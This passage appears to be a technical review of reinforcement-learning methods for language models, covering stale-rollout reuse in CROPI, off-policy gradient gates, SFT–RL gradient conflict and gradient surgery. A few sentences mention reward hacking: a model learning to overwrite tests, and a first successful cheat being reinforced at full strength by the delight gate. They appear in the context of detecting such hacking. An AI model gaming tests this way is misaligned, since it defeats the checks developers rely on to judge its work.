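CROPI's developers measured 319.8 seconds for a rollout step and 35.9 seconds for a forward and backward pass on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with up to 8,192 tokens per sequence. Reusing old rollouts also saved time in their training runs, which limited answers to 2,048 tokens. A whole training step took about 94 seconds in those runs, so generating new rollouts for all 47,000 problems would have taken up to 9.5 hours per ranking. Computing gradients on the old rollouts took 1.2 hours.

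CROPI samples eight rollouts per problem from the initial model and stores them. Every 200 steps, it estimates each problem's gradient at the current parameters:

estimated gradient = average over rollouts and tokens of ρ · A · ∇ log π

Here A is the rollout's advantage within its group of eight, and ρ is the token's importance weight relative to the initial model. The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on new rollouts for the chosen problems. A poor estimate can therefore lead to a poor choice of problems, but the updates are still computed from new rollouts.

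*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) argues that token-level weights like these become less reliable as the model drifts. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if the current and initial models remain close. The developers say that the estimated KL divergence from the initial model, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, usually stays below 0.1 in this kind of training. If that is an average per token, as is common in training logs, it's a weak guarantee. A divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over a 300-token solution, which would make a typical solution about 10¹³ times more likely under the current model than under the initial one. At 0.001 per token, the factor would be only about 1.35.

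### The comparison at step 200

The CROPI paper also compares the gradients directly. It uses a model trained for 200 steps and 50 problems that both the trained model and the initial model sometimes solved and sometimes failed in eight attempts. For each problem, it computes one gradient from the trained model's rollouts and another from the initial model's rollouts. The cosine similarity between the two gradients exceeded 0.6 for 40 of the 50 problems.

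A cosine of 0.6 is high for gradients from two separate sets of eight rollouts. If the two gradients share only the true policy gradient and have equal noise, noise makes up 40% of each one's squared length. But they may also share a component that is the same for every problem, such as a push toward the required answer format. Comparing the fresh gradient for one problem with the old-rollout gradient for a different problem would test this, but the developers report no such control. If mismatched problems also had cosines near 0.6, the result would be weak evidence about individual problems.

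Their second measure gives some reason for concern. For each problem, they found the 10% of problems with the most similar gradients, once using fresh rollouts and once using old ones. The two lists shared only 28.8% of their entries. The overlap expected by chance is about 10% if each problem is excluded from its own list, and about 27% if it is included. The rankings therefore match only weakly, even though most of the paired cosines are high. CROPI's actual task is somewhat easier because it compares each problem with a validation gradient averaged over many problems, so the 28.8% doesn't directly measure how often it chooses the right ones.

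The top score also rose after the first ranking. At step 0, when the stored rollouts were still on-policy, the highest-scoring problem had an alignment of 0.22 with the validation gradient for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In the four later rankings, the highest score was between 0.54 and 0.57. Learning may have made the problems' gradients more alike. Or the old rollouts may share patterns that the model no longer produces, so their gradients all push against those patterns.

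Old rollouts can make gradients more alike without making them better. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with rollouts that were 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old. The gradients of consecutive steps were nearly perpendicular with fresh rollouts, but their cosines became large and unstable with old ones. The model's performance then collapsed, at about step 220 for a lag of 8, step 150 for 16 and step 130 for 32. This is a reason to distrust high agreement among gradients that all come from old rollouts. The cosines aren't a baseline for CROPI's 0.6, though, because they compare different steps and usually different problems.

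### Recomputing the gradients

The CROPI paper compares four ways of choosing problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The accuracies are averages over MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and exclude the problems from both benchmarks that were used for validation.

| Training problems | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| All | 69.42% |
| Random 10%, redrawn every 200 steps | 68.04% |
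| Top 10% by gradient alignment at the start | 68.70% |
| Top 10% by gradient alignment, recomputed every 200 steps | 70.26% |

The initial ranking used on-policy gradients, because the initial model had just written the rollouts. Later rankings used the same rollouts at newer checkpoints and gave a better result than the initial ranking, even though the rollouts were no longer on-policy. This suggests that a problem's useful gradient direction changes during training and that a developer should recompute it, even if generating new rollouts would take too much compute.

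Repetition could also explain the 1.56-point gap. A fixed 10% is about 4,700 problems, and 1,000 steps with 128 problems each go through them about 27 times. With a new selection every 200 steps, the model sees each selected set only about five times. Variety alone doesn't explain the gain, because the random selections also changed and they did worst. But the best problems may stop being useful after enough repetition. A better control would rank the problems once and move to the next 10% of that ranking every 200 steps.

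Nearly all of the gap also comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 78.58% to 81.36%, while accuracy on MATH rose from 58.82% to 59.17%. Among the 100 problems that aligned best with the GSM8K validation gradient, the share from GSM8K's training set rose from 71% to 99% over the run. Recomputing may have helped partly by finding more problems of the same type, which a developer could do without gradients. A simple filter based on the initial model's pass rate reached 69.26%, better than choosing once by gradient alignment.

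The comparison can't show how much reusing old rollouts hurt the results, because both gradient methods reused them. Measuring this would require a fifth run with new rollouts for each ranking. The developers checked gradient agreement only at step 200, although they reused the same rollouts at steps 400, 600 and 800.

Old rollouts also have a limit that weighting cannot remove. A group of rollouts that all pass or all fail gives no gradient, so CROPI could score only about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems. A problem that the initial model always failed stayed unscored even after the model had learned to solve it. A developer watching for reward hacking faces the same limit. If the model first learns to overwrite the tests at step 300, rollouts from step 0 provide no gradient for that behavior.

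### Training on stale rollouts

Other systems use stale rollouts for the updates themselves and allow much less delay. GRPO typically makes about four updates with each batch, according to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026). In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number from 4 to 16 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered average accuracy with every algorithm tested. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also finds that a larger lag slows early learning.

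*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares an on-policy gradient, which uses all the samples in a single step, with the standard off-policy GRPO gradient. The two gradients, measured on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had nearly equal lengths (98% and 100%), but their main directions differed by an average of 47.4°.

For each weight matrix, the researchers took the 128 input directions that account for most of each gradient and measured the angles between the resulting subspaces, rather than between the gradient vectors themselves. Two random subspaces of this size in a layer with 3,584 inputs would be about 81° apart, so an angle of 47.4° means the gradients had much in common. It is still a larger change than discarding every sample with a negative advantage, which moved the gradient by 40.5° on the same measure. The paper gives no angle between two independent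 on-policy batches, which would show how much of the 47.4° is ordinary noise.

Clipping is one cause of the difference. GRPO ignores a token if its importance weight has already moved too far in the direction the update would push it. Unlikely tokens have the most variable weights, so clipping removes them most often, but they also contribute most of the gradient. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave a gradient only 27.8° from the full one and about four times as long, which is possible because the other tokens partly cancel it. But without clipping, the off-policy gradient was about 200 times as long as the clipped one and 50.7° away from it. CROPI's formula has no clipping, so a few tokens with large weights could dominate its estimates.

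Stale data can also change where training ends up. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model with a separate parameter for each answer. The model was trained on samples from its initial version to maximize reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from that version. The usual policy gradient, without importance weights, did not converge to the best policy, because the reward and penalty gradients cancel there only if the reward gradient is computed on samples from the current model.

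Their alternative puts the penalty inside each answer's score:

R(y) = r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_initial(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, every answer to a prompt has the same R. Training can therefore minimize the variance of R over samples from any source that covers all the possible answers. Off-policy, this gradient generally differs from the policy gradient at each step, but it becomes zero at the same optimum. A method can thus learn from fixed text successfully without matching the RL gradient along the way.

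### Failures that the model no longer makes

Old rollouts contain mistakes that the current model has learned to avoid. On the 100 problems that CROPI ranked highest for MATH late in training, the current model's pass rate was about 87%, and the initial model's was about 53%. Nearly half of the stored rollouts on these problems were therefore failures.

In *Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) argues that such failures are the most harmful part of stale data. If the current model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.001, on-policy training will rarely sample it. If an older model gave it a probability of 0.1, the answer will appear a hundred times as often in that model's rollouts, each time with a negative advantage. The current model has little left to learn from these updates, and they can fill a batch with noise perpendicular to the true gradient.

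The clearest demonstration uses a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits. It guesses a digit and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right, but is never given the correct label. Osband trained the network on guesses from a copy of itself that was 1,000 updates behind. With no correction, the policy gradient had essentially no correlation with the true one, and the error rate stayed at 90%, which is chance for ten digits. Exact importance weights partly restored the correlation and reduced the error rate to about 8% after 10,000 steps.

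Osband's own method reached about 2% and had a higher cosine with the true policy gradient than the importance-weighted version did. It multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate that depends on "delight", a quantity introduced in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026):

delight = advantage × (−log π(action))

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−delight))

The second factor in delight is the action's surprisal, which is large when the action is unlikely under the current model. A common action gets a gate of about one half whether it succeeds or fails. For an action with a probability of 0.001, an advantage of +0.5 gives a gate of 0.97, while an advantage of −0.5 gives 0.03. The gate therefore keeps unlikely successes and nearly removes unlikely failures, and it can be computed without the older model's probabilities.

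Exact importance weighting differs because it ignores the advantage. If the older model gave the same action a probability of 0.1, the action's weight is 0.01 whether it succeeded or failed. Osband proves that no gate based only on the current model's probability can suppress rare failures while keeping rare successes. Importance weights also depend on the older model's probability, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, but they don't distinguish successes from failures either.

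Exact importance weighting gives the right gradient on average, which Osband does not dispute, but its variance is a problem in a finite batch. Suppose the current network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.97, while the older copy guesses evenly among all ten. Correct guesses then make up a tenth of the data and get a weight of 9.7, and a batch of 100 is equivalent to about 11 on-policy samples. The gated gradient is biased even with unlimited data, but at realistic batch sizes its lower noise can bring it closer to the true direction. Osband also does not claim that stale data must ruin the direction of the expected gradient. With a single choice among several answers, lowering a wrong answer's probability still helps raise the right one's.

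Another test on the digits supports the view that the noise comes mainly from failures. Osband set the baseline to zero, so wrong guesses had no effect and right ones had a positive weight. The uncorrected gradient then did about as well as the gated one, and importance weighting did worse than no correction. Learning only from successes resembles SFT on correct answers, but a contrastive pair also includes an example that the developer subtracts. If the current model would never write that example, subtracting it could add the same kind of noise to the reference direction.

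The gated gradient is sometimes a poor stand-in for the policy gradient, because it gives nearly full weight to a success that the current model would almost never produce, much as SFT does with an unlikely demonstration. Osband's experiments are also much smaller than language-model RL. The largest network is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learns to reverse short sequences. Trained with old samples, faulty samples, corrupted rewards and a few supplied correct answers, it reversed sequences of up to about 13 tokens with the gate and about 3.5 with importance weighting.

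Reward hacking is a particular risk for this method. A model's first successful cheat is an unlikely action with a high reward, so the gate passes its gradient at almost full strength, as it would for a valuable discovery. Osband calls such cases "false delight" and recommends checking the samples with the highest delight for reward hacking and grading errors.

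## Training on demonstrations and rewards at the same time

Old rollouts can't contain a solution method that the model never tried. To supply one, a developer can add an SFT loss on demonstrations to the RL loss. The training program then computes a demonstration gradient and a policy gradient at the same checkpoint, which allows a direct comparison.

### How often the two gradients conflict

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on both the SFT and GRPO losses and recorded a "conflict ratio" between the two gradients for 100 steps. The ratio averaged 0.505 overall and between 0.499 and 0.513 in each ten-step window. They conclude that the two objectives conflict persistently.

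The paper gives no formula for the ratio. It can't be a simple count of conflicting steps, because every ten-step average would then be a multiple of 0.1, and the reported averages aren't. The ratio is probably the share of parameters for which the two gradients have opposite signs, because the paper uses that measure elsewhere for weight changes.

On this reading, a ratio of 0.5 is what two unrelated gradients would give. If the entries of both gradients follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the share of opposite signs is

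share = arccos(cosine) / π

A share of 0.505 then corresponds to a cosine of about −0.016. Across the ten windows, the cosine ranges from about −0.041 to +0.003 and is negative in nine. The slight opposition may therefore be real, but the gradients are close to perpendicular.

The normal assumption matters because a sign count weights every parameter equally, while a cosine depends mostly on the largest entries. Suppose 1% of the coordinates hold 90% of each gradient's squared length. If the two gradients are exactly opposed on those coordinates and have random signs elsewhere, the share of opposite signs is also 0.505, but the cosine is about −0.9. A sign count alone therefore can't establish that the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

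Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, avoid this problem by calling two gradients conflicting if the inner product of the whole vectors is negative. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gradients conflicted in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2%. Two unrelated vectors also have a negative inner product half the time. The number of heads in 2,741 fair coin tosses has a mean of about 1,370 and a standard deviation of about 26, so 1,322 is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

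The count shows how often the cosine was negative, not how large it was. If the cosines are normally distributed and 48.2% are negative, their average is positive but only about a twentieth of their standard deviation. Yu and colleagues plot the cosines only for the conflicting mini-batches.

CORD's second loss is on-policy distillation, so it doesn't use demonstrations either. A teacher, which is the same model with written advice added to its prompt, scores the tokens that the student has sampled. The gradients of the two losses therefore come from the same text and differ only in how they weight each token. Their signs are still unrelated, which suggests that a difference in weighting is enough to remove most of the agreement.

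Neither paper measures the noise ceiling, the highest cosine that sampling noise would allow. If two independent batches give policy gradients with a cosine of 0.04 and demonstration gradients with a cosine of 0.5, correcting for noise changes a measured cosine of −0.016 to about −0.11. If those cosines are 0.65 and 0.9, the corrected value is only about −0.02. The correction is harder for CORD because both gradients come from the same rollouts and share some sampling noise. A better test would freeze the model, average each gradient over many separate mini-batches, and compute one cosine between the averages. The existing measurements are consistent with nearly perpendicular gradients, but also with moderate agreement or opposition hidden by noise.

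### Size and sign of the total weight changes

Adding up many updates averages out some noise, so total weight changes might show a relationship that single batches don't. Yuan and colleagues compared two public checkpoints that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems, one with SFT and one with RL. SFT moved the weights about 30 times as far as RL. The two changes had opposite signs on 44.91% of the parameters, which the paper calls "severe sign interference".

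But 44.91% is less than the 50% expected by chance. Under the normal assumption, it corresponds to a cosine of about +0.16, which is mild agreement. Unchanged weights could also explain the figure, since a change of zero has no sign. If RL left a tenth of the weights unchanged and the remaining signs were random, the changes would have opposite signs for about 45% of all weights.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at the largest tenth of the RL changes, where 48.33% had the opposite sign to the SFT change. When they kept only the largest tenth of the SFT changes and set the rest to zero, the figure dropped to 7.1%. They infer that many of the conflicts come from small, unimportant entries. The drop is not evidence for this, because a deleted change can't conflict with anything, and deleting 90% of the SFT changes at random would have reduced the figure even further, to about 4.8%.

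The 30-fold difference in size may depend largely on the training settings. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, and Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL in their own runs on other models.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared three methods of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by counting the weights each left unchanged. They stored the weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away small relative changes. SFT left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, on-policy distillation 51.6% and RL 77.2%. The changes still visible after rounding were mostly to weights that started small under RL, but were not concentrated in small weights under SFT.

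The SFT figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because SFT started from the base model and used ten times the learning rate, while distillation and RL both started from the finished SFT model. Distillation and RL are easier to compare because they also used the same learning rate and maths problems, and both trained on the model's own rollouts. Distillation still changed about twice as many weights, likely because the teacher scores each token separately, while GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. So some of the difference between SFT and RL appears even when the model writes all the text itself.

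### The same text under different losses

To isolate the effect of the loss, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model six times, each time with a different loss, on solutions drawn from one set. A larger DeepSeek model, the teacher, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and a program marked each final answer right or wrong. All six runs trained small LoRA adapters from the same random starting values. Nikolich and colleagues later added online GRPO, which uses the Qwen model's own rollouts.

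| Loss | Treatment of the text | Cosine of total weight change with SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RFT | SFT on right answers only | 0.977 |
| RIFT | SFT with answers weighted by reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Teacher answers weighted by advantage | about 0.74 |
| DFT | SFT with each token weighted by its probability | 0.572 |
| DPO | Right answer raised relative to a wrong one | about 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Student's own rollouts weighted by advantage | 0.025 |

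Removing the wrong answers or weighting answers by reward barely changed the gradient's direction. DFT changed it much more, even though it ignores the reward. This fits the earlier point that DFT's token weights can change the gradient's direction even for a single demonstration.

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of right and wrong answers. Its first update follows the gradient of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so the part they share cancels. The resulting update was almost perpendicular to SFT's, even though both methods used text from the same teacher. So training on text from the same source doesn't guarantee that two updates will point in similar directions. DPO also had a learning rate ten times smaller and used about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 answers for the other losses, and either difference could have contributed to this result.

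In the conference abstract, Nikolich and colleagues describe most offline RL for reasoning as "SFT in disguise". For offline GRPO, part of the resemblance is built into the loss. Their advantage for answer i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean reward of the group + 0.1

The added 0.1 raises the weight of every teacher answer by the same amount, right or wrong, so the loss is ordinary GRPO plus one tenth of the SFT loss. Wrong answers still get a negative weight if the teacher also solved the problem at least once. If the teacher's four answers are all right or all wrong, the GRPO term is zero and only the SFT term remains. The small number of DPO pairs suggests that the teacher rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same problem, in which case most of the data would have had only the SFT term. A run without the 0.1 would show how much of the 0.74 remains.

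Online GRPO gave the lowest cosine, which Nikolich and colleagues attribute to on-policy sampling. But the online run also lacked the SFT term, had fewer training steps, and moved the weights only about a tenth as far as SFT. The paper gives two different learning rates for the online run, and a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two SFT runs to about 0.55.

There is no good measure of noise for the online runs either. Nikolich and colleagues trained a second on-policy model with DAPO, a close variant of GRPO, and the cosine between the two on-policy weight changes was −0.16. If two such similar methods produce such different weight changes, a cosine of 0.025 between the RL and SFT changes is weak evidence about what RL learned. The online GRPO model may not have learned much, since it solved 93.7% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 94.0% before training,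 and gained one problem out of 30 on a harder test. Useful controls would be to repeat online GRPO with a different seed and to run SFT on the student's own correct rollouts, where the SFT gradient should start close to the policy gradient.

Even two runs of the same method can produce weight changes with a low cosine. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with another random seed, the cosine was 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. LoRA writes each weight change as the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts with random values, so the seed determines which inputs the adapter can respond to early on. The main output directions still agreed at 0.99, and a model halfway between the two runs performed about as well as either. A low cosine between two adapters with different seeds therefore doesn't show that the models learned different things. All the runs in the table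 share a seed, so seed differences can't explain the low cosines, though sharing a seed does raise the high ones.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of the text's source more directly by keeping the distillation loss fixed and replacing the student's fresh rollouts with off-policy ones. The stable rank of the total weight change, roughly the number of directions that carry most of it, followed almost the same path during training. Replacing most of the distillation signal with an RL advantage changed that path. This suggests that the loss affects the number of directions more than the source of the text does. It doesn't show whether the updates point in similar directions, because two updates with the same rank can be perpendicular.

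### What mixing does to accuracy

Yuan and colleagues evaluated several ways of combining SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 |
| SFT | 44.1 |
| RL | 45.5 |
| RL with an added SFT loss | 40.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 |
| LUFFY | 49.2 |
| SFT and RL weight changes added together | 47.8 |
| The same, with tuned proportions (DoTS) | 49.3 |

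Adding an SFT loss to RL gave a lower score than either method alone, and it was worse than plain SFT on all six benchmarks. The two kinds of training can still be combined, since running one after the other beat either method alone, and so did training two models separately and adding their weight changes at full strength. DoTS, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, keeps only the largest changes from each model and searches for the best proportions in which to combine them. Each row is a single trained or merged model, so the differences among the best three are too small to rank them.

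Perpendicular gradients can both help because neither undoes the other's work, at least for small steps. Let g be the policy gradient and s the demonstration gradient. A step of size η along g + s changes the expected reward by approximately

η · (‖g‖² + ⟨g, s⟩)

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the second term is zero, so the reward rises as much as it would with g alone, and the demonstrations become more likely by the same amount as with s alone. For example, SFT might teach a model a proof technique that it never tries on its own, while RL teaches it to check its arithmetic. The demonstration gradient then doesn't help predict the current RL update, but the model can benefit from both.

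The formula also shows that a small negative cosine can matter when s is much longer than g. Suppose s is 30 times as long as g and their cosine is −0.016. The second term is then −0.48‖g‖², so the model loses almost half of the reward it would have gained. With the same lengths, the reward falls if the cosine is below −0.033. If s is only a hundredth as long as g, even exactly opposite gradients reduce the gain by just 1%. A developer therefore needs the relative lengths of the gradients as well as their cosine to judge whether a conflict matters.

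Differences in length can interfere with RL even when the gradients are exactly perpendicular. Adam roughly fixes the size of the whole step, so a much longer demonstration gradient leaves little of it for RL. The formula also holds only for small steps. A large step along s can move the model to a point where g no longer raises the reward. These effects could explain why the added SFT loss did so badly, but Yuan and colleagues do not report gradient lengths during joint training.

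LUFFY (Yan et al., 2025) weights a demonstration by how far its reward is above the group average. For each problem, it puts one teacher solution into a GRPO group with seven of the model's own rollouts. If the teacher's solution is right and all seven rollouts fail, the solution's reward is 0.875 above the average. The difference falls to 0.125 if six rollouts pass and to zero if all seven pass. LUFFY therefore stops training the model to imitate the solution once the model has learned to solve the problem, whereas training with an ordinary SFT loss would continue to do so.

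Joint training can still fail. On the weaker Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, LUFFY averaged 13.2 when Yuan and colleagues limited it to shorter demonstrations, but zero when they added longer, harder ones. The model could learn from the harder demonstrations without LUFFY's joint loss. SFT alone on them reached 17.3, and combining the resulting model with a separately trained RL model reached 22.6.

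Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that the order of training matters too, because SFT makes much larger changes than RL and overwrites what RL taught if it comes second. When they discarded a random half of the gradient's coordinates at every step, final accuracy fell by 0.7 points for SFT and 4.23 for RL. They conclude that RL's updates are less redundant, but RL may simply have needed more steps, since its accuracy gap had begun to close by about step 110. Their method alternates between RL and SFT, and during SFT it freezes the parameters that RL has changed most.

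### Removing the conflicting part

Gradient surgery tries to keep the demonstration gradient from working against RL. When the two gradients have a negative inner product, the training program subtracts the opposing component:

new s = s − (⟨g, s⟩ / ‖g‖²) · g

For example, if g = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 3), projection changes s to (0, 3). To first order, the combined step then raises the reward as much as g alone would, although Adam can reintroduce some of the conflict. Projection used to counter reward hacking works similarly, but it removes a fixed reference direction from the RL gradient.

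If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, surgery removes almost nothing. At a cosine of −0.02, the opposing component is 2% of the length of s. Removing it should make little difference to training, though it can matter if s is much longer than g.

A cruder rule discards the whole SFT gradient whenever it conflicts with the RL gradient. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to text classification. The model first guesses a label, then reasons and gives a final answer. SFT trains the guess, and RL trains the rest. This combination was more accurate than SFT or GRPO alone for all three models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, on all four datasets. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, a Qwen model reached 92.45% accuracy with the combination, 91.35% with SFT alone and 82.50% with GRPO alone.

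Zeng and colleagues did not test the method without the discarding rule, so we don't know how much the rule contributes. If the cosines are negative about half the time by chance, the rule discards about half of the SFT updates more or less at random. Halving the weight of the SFT loss might work equally well, and would be the natural control.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient surgery separately in *CGL*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to operate phone apps, one category of apps after another. RL used the model's own attempts, and SFT supplied the correct action when every attempt fell short. Surgery raised the share of correct steps from 81.90% to 82.10%, and from 82.23% to 82.33% in a version that also adjusted the weight of the SFT loss during training. Gains this small would be expected if the gradients were nearly perpendicular, and they may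 be within the variation between runs.

Yu and colleagues report much larger gains from projecting the distillation gradient away from the RL gradient. On household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, the projection improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under all three training recipes they tried, by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9 percentage points. In WebShop, the model gained 3.6 and 3.9 points with two recipes and lost 0.3 with the third.

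The projection seems to change the gradient too little to explain the gain of 15.9 points. In ALFWorld runs with a similar recipe, the weighted distillation gradient was typically about 1% as long as the RL gradient, so removing any part of it could change the combined gradient by only about 1%. The recipe with the largest gain also has a distillation gradient that doesn't depend on the teacher's scores, which is why Yu and colleagues left it out of their 7-billion-parameter comparison. This gradient makes every sampled token more likely. For fresh rollouts, the average of such a gradient is close to zero, so the projection was mostly acting on noise. Without projection, the recipe scored 65.0%, below the 71.3% of plain GRPO, which suggests that this baseline run was unlucky.

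They also compared several forms of surgery in WebShop, using another distillation loss at two weights. The numbers are success rates.

| Rule | Distillation weight 0.001 | Distillation weight 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No projection | 55.75% | 56.75% |
| Project distillation, only on conflict | 59.35% | 61.85% |
| Project distillation, always | 62.65% | 61.25% |
| Project RL, only on conflict | 58.35% | 61.90% |
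| Project RL, always | 38.90% | 62.10% |
| Project both, only on conflict | 63.10% | 58.85% |

At the lower weight, projecting the distillation gradient at every step worked better than projecting it only when it conflicted with the RL gradient, and at the higher weight it worked about as well. This suggests that surgery doesn't help by removing opposition. If it did, projecting at every step should have done worse, because it also removes the part of the distillation gradient that agrees with RL.

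Each entry comes from one training run, and differences between runs appear to be large. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues report 55.55% for nominally the same configuration as the 61.85% entry, with the same model, loss, weight and projection rule. That 6.3-point difference is larger than the gain from projection in any of the WebShop recipes. In five short ALFWorld runs that continued from one shared checkpoint, projecting the distillation gradient raised success in three settings and lowered it in two.

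## Ranking rollouts by their agreement with reference answers

A developer can also use demonstrations only to choose which rollouts to train on, and leave them out of the update. The training program drops rollouts whose gradients point against the demonstration gradient, so the demonstration gradient only has to rank the rollouts correctly.

### From one training step to an influence score

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. The exact test is to remove an example, train again and compare the two models, which costs too much to repeat for every example. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimate the effect from gradients instead. They use the same first-order formula as CROPI, with losses in place of rewards. After a small gradient step of size η on a training example z, the loss ℓ on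 another example z′ falls by about

η · ⟨∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

Their method, TracIn, adds this up over every step that used z, or in practice over a few saved checkpoints. A positive total means training on z reduced the loss on z′.

On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978, so the formula is accurate for small steps of plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, calls the ideal version unrealistic because it assumes one example per step and no momentum.

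Pruthi and colleagues also used TracIn to find wrong labels. They mislabelled 10% of a set of images, and more than 80% of the mislabelled ones appeared in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with under half for two other methods. But they scored each image against itself, which gives η‖∇ℓ(z)‖², so the ranking depended only on gradient length. Length also affects ordinary TracIn scores. A rollout whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.02 with the target gradient outranks one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.15.

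### What changes in RL

Removing one example from a supervised dataset leaves the other examples unchanged, but removing a rollout in RL changes the model and therefore the rollouts it generates later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by attributing only the changes within one round of training, when the buffer of rollouts is fixed.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such local scores miss. They trained simulated robots for two rounds, removed random subsets of 4,096 records, and retrained 32 times per subset with new rollouts in the later round. The rank correlation between TracIn's predictions and the measured effects was 0.055 ± 0.102 on one robot and 0.138 ± 0.037 on the other. Their own estimator, which follows each record's effect through later updates, did better but still predicted little of the effect of removing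 data, with correlations of 0.191 and 0.218.

RL also needs a target to replace the validation loss. The natural choice is the expected reward on validation problems, whose gradient is a policy gradient. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents, proves that GRPO's gradient on validation tasks is an unbiased estimate of the solve-rate gradient, assuming on-policy rollouts, pass/fail rewards, and no clipping or KL penalty. (If the group average includes a rollout's own reward, the gradient shrinks slightly but keeps its direction.) Yang and colleagues use this kind of target. The SFT gradient on human-written answers has no such guarantee, because those answers aren't sampled from the model or weighted by their advantages.

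### How I-PPO filters rollouts

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use written answers anyway. Their method, I-PPO, adds a filter to PPO, which takes its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the reward. In each round, the model answers 64 questions eight times each, giving 512 rollouts. The training program then takes four steps:

1. Compute the average SFT gradient over a validation set of human-preferred worked answers, at the current parameters.
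2. Compute the PPO gradient of each rollout separately.
3. Take the inner product of the two as the rollout's score, and discard rollouts with negative scores.
4. Weight each remaining rollout by its score divided by the average score, and train on them with PPO.

The validation set is the one that comes with the dataset or, if there is none, 10% of the training data. Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute per round.

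Shu and colleagues started from five models that had already gone through SFT and tested them on mathematics, Olympiad physics and everyday social reasoning. The table gives the percentage of sampled GSM8K answers that were correct.

| Model | SFT | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rho, 1B | 39.26 | 39.68 | 40.26 | 46.10 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 59.95 | 61.30 | 62.03 | 68.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 55.63 | 61.10 | 59.09 | 69.94 |
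| Phi-3, 4B | 65.41 | 68.92 | 67.65 | 73.36 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 32.99 | 51.07 | 55.69 | 68.26 |

I-PPO beat PPO by 5.7 to 12.6 points here. Under majority voting, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.2 points, so a large part of the improvement came from giving the right answer more consistently. Shu and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons across three datasets and three measures, but their standard errors come from "five independent runs of the trained model", which appears to mean repeated evaluation of one model. If so, the errors leave out the variation between training runs.

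On the 1-billion-parameter model, discarding a random half of the rollouts performed worse than I-PPO, so a smaller buffer alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison isn't fully matched, because I-PPO discards fewer rollouts early in training and more later. Removing the weights in step 4 also reduced performance on all five models.

### What a positive score means

If the rollouts are fresh and each has a single advantage A, the score simplifies to

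score = A · ⟨∇ log π(rollout), average ∇ log π(reference answer)⟩

If the step-by-step format shared by the model's and the human answers makes the inner product positive for almost every rollout, the score will almost always have the same sign as the advantage. I-PPO would then keep the better-than-average rollouts and drop the rest, which a filter based on advantages could do without reference answers. The relation is looser in practice because PPO computes a separate advantage for each token, but Shu and colleagues did not compare I-PPO with such a filter.

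They had GPT-4o classify the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers, and the results suggest that the scores partly reflect reasoning quality. On mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.31% of the rollouts with negative scores used shortcuts, compared with 11.41% of those with positive scores. Broken logic appeared in 2.14% of the rollouts with negative scores and 0.78% of those with positive scores. The other four models showed the same pattern.

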